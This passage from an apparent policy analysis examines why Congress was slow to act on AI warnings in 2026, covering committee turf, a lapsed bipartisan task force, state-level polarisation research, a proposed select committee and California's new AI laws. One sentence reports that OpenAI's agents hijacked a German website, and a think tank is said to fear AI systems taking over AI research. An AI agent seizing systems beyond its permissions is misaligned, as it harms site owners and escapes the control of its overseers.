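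There is almost no direct evidence in this case that committee jurisdiction, the division of subjects between committees, delayed anything. Some members worry about it, as their reaction to a proposed AI committee shows, but no public account says that a dispute between committees delayed any of September's bills. There is clearer evidence that the majority party controls who hears from whom. *House Democrats fume as GOP cuts Intelligence Committee out* (Solender and Curi, 2026) reports that House Republicans left the Intelligence Committee out of a briefing by Huang in late November, and that Democrats said they had no part in the decision. By 4 December, the committee had its own briefing scheduled for the following week.

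Turnover doesn't explain the best example in Congress of attention lapsing very well. Mike Johnson and Hakeem Jeffries had set up a House task force on AI, led by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Ted Lieu. Jeffries' *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report* (2024) announced the task force's findings that December, a few weeks before the Congress ended. In February 2025 Obernolte told Axios (2025) that House members were still discussing what the task force would look like that year.

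Jeffries later said that "Republicans abandoned" it, according to MeriTalk, and in December 2025 he created a commission made up only of Democrats. Obernolte and Lieu, who had learned the most, were both still in the House and working on AI in 2026, but Congress no longer had a place where the two parties had to work on the subject together.

Secrecy did slow things down. OpenAI's agents had also hijacked a German website in May, and its officials knew for weeks before Reuters revealed it in September, according to Irwin. The senators sent their draft bill to AI companies and advocacy groups for comment, but not to the public. Since nobody knows who attended the briefing on 16 September, voters can't ask those senators what they did about it. But members knew enough to act by mid-September, so secrecy can't explain why they didn't.

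AI also changes faster than Congress works. While Senate negotiators were stuck on one bill, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra at the start of September, decided later that month that GPT-6.1 Astra was too risky to release, and launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, most of its rules would not apply until mid-2028. This makes every delay more serious. But the senators were arguing about state laws and the powers of the Commerce Department, and they would have had the same argument whatever models had been released.

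### How AI becomes a party issue

Between 2019 and 2022, AI bills in US state legislatures often had support from both parties. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff studied how legislatures handled AI in those years in *How New Issues Become Polarized*. They invited 7,355 state legislators to take a survey in December 2021, and 129 offices in 44 states responded. They also examined four debates over AI regulations that became law in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois.

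They identify four things that can turn a new subject into a partisan one. The parties may define the problem differently, for example as a threat to civil rights or as a race with China. They may prefer different remedies. A bill's advocates may be visibly aligned with one side. The bill may also become part of a subject on which the parties already have fixed positions. Earlier research had found that local officials of both parties supported using AI to plan for natural disasters, whereas anything to do with criminal justice revives old disputes.

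A skilled sponsor can therefore choose where to place a bill, which Jacobson and colleagues call "subsystem shopping". The early bills also benefited because legislators deferred to nonpartisan experts, especially academics. A Republican and a Democrat who distrusted each other's allies could both accept a professor's account of what an algorithm did. This became harder as lobbying grew more organised and legislators moved from mild measures to stronger ones.

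The finding is encouraging for people who brief politicians, but the evidence is limited. Fewer than 2% of the legislators answered the survey, and those who did were probably more interested in AI than the rest. The case studies include only bills that passed, so they can't show how often a bill failed even though its sponsor had brought in respected academics. All of this happened before ChatGPT, when few voters had an opinion about AI and few companies were spending money to influence it.

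Several of the triggers were present in Congress in September 2026. Cruz described AI development as a race with China, Warner described it as a safety problem, and they wanted different remedies. The president blamed Democrats for the public's fears. Party was still a poor guide to what individual politicians thought. The Republican senator Josh Hawley, for example, called for mandatory testing before models are released. The same share of Trump's and Kamala Harris's supporters, 17%, thought AI was almost certain to destroy humanity.

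Whether politicians defer to experts depends partly on who invites them. Hinton's opinion of AI has nothing to do with American party politics, but the senator who arranged for him to speak had already announced a ban on superintelligence. A Republican might reasonably have seen the briefing as part of the campaign for that ban. The same three speakers would have been harder to dismiss if one senator from each party had invited them.

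### A committee to learn on everyone's behalf

A select committee on AI would give Congress a more lasting way to follow the subject. A chamber creates this kind of panel for a particular purpose, often for a limited time. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, proposed a bipartisan one after Coxon's warning, and Lieu had privately suggested the same to his party's leaders. Obernolte, a Republican, was already pushing for a House version in February 2025, before the September alarm.

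The Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI* argues for a panel with members from both the House and the Senate. Supporters of such a panel think the existing committees are too slow and too divided. The think tank, which is close to the Democrats, is most worried about AI systems that take over AI research, and considers the danger urgent enough to justify a special panel. The panel could also keep the same staff on the subject for two years, so that Congress would not have to start again after each incident.

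Some members object that a new committee would clash with the existing ones. The objection is reasonable, because AI agents in banks, weapons and hospitals already concern three different sets of committees, and each would lose influence if a new panel handled all three areas. A panel without the power to send bills to the floor would threaten the existing committees less, but it would depend on them to act on what it learned.

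The Democrats' own commission offers a possible compromise. Rep. Zoe Lofgren's *Leader Jeffries Announces New House Democratic Commission on AI* (2025) lists the senior Democrats on the Science Committee and the Energy and Commerce Committee among the commission's co-chairs. They are less likely to fight a body they help to run. A bipartisan version could give the chairs of those committees the same role.

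A senior Democrat on another committee, who thought Coxon was wrong, gave Solender a frank argument for the select committee. Speaking anonymously, the lawmaker said "it would be a waste" for staff to spend time learning a lot about AI when a select committee could "do that work for me".

This makes some sense, because Congress already divides its work this way and 535 offices can't each become expert in AI. But every member would still vote on the committee's bills, and a member who has learned nothing about AI can't tell whether the committee has done its job well and will probably follow the party leadership. The same lawmaker admitted that Congress needs "a better handle" on AI. Members' own staff would at least need to know enough to question the committee's work. Congress also learned from the closure of its Office of Technology Assessment that a body that studies issues on every member's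 behalf may have few defenders when somebody wants to abolish it.

The proposal seems to be waiting for the new Congress. In September, Jeffries had not decided whether to pursue it if his party won, although most of Solender's sources thought it had wide support and a decent chance. His party has since won, but he did not appear to have announced a decision by early December.

One of Jeffries' staff had built an AI program, largely with Anthropic's Claude, that tracked politicians' posts and suggested what he should say. It generated a memo on how he should respond to the September alarm. According to a Washington Sun report described by Mesa, the advice was to pursue "hearings/oversight" on AI "rather than a bill", and to avoid echoing Coxon because Anthropic had donated to Democrats. Jeffries' office said he didn't know about the program and never used its material, so the memo doesn't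 indicate what he will do.

### Where attention lasted longer

California kept working on frontier AI for two years, through a veto, an expert report and a new law, and it passed more laws in 2026. On 9 September, the day after Coxon's post, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills that set up systems to certify independent AI evaluators and register AI auditors. On 30 September, while Cruz and Klobuchar's talks were stalled, he signed 13 more, including one that stops employers from relying on AI alone to discipline or fire workers. Lau and colleagues record that he also vetoed several bills that trade unions supported.

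Coxon was not responsible for any of these bills, because the legislature had written, debated and passed them by the end of August, when its session finished. Alarm in September may have made them easier to sign. When the same alarm reached Washington, the leading bill there was still an unpublished draft.

The calendar also had the opposite effect in California, where Newsom had to decide on each of that year's bills by September 30. In Congress, Cruz could delay a decision just by objecting, and he had no deadline for offering an alternative.

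The Canadian parliamentary hearings that ControlAI attributes to its briefings may be another example. A series of hearings lets members hear different witnesses, notice where the witnesses disagree and return with better questions, and anyone can read the testimony later. Senators had none of these advantages on 16 September. But the link to the briefings is ControlAI's own claim, and holding hearings is still far short of passing a law.

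Deadlines and public hearings may not be enough for Congress. Democrats hold both the governor's office and the legislature in California, so nobody there had to make a deal with someone like Cruz. From January the Democrats will control both chambers of Congress, and Johnson will no longer decide what the House votes on. But they will still need some Republican votes to get most bills through the Senate, and Trump can veto whatever passes.
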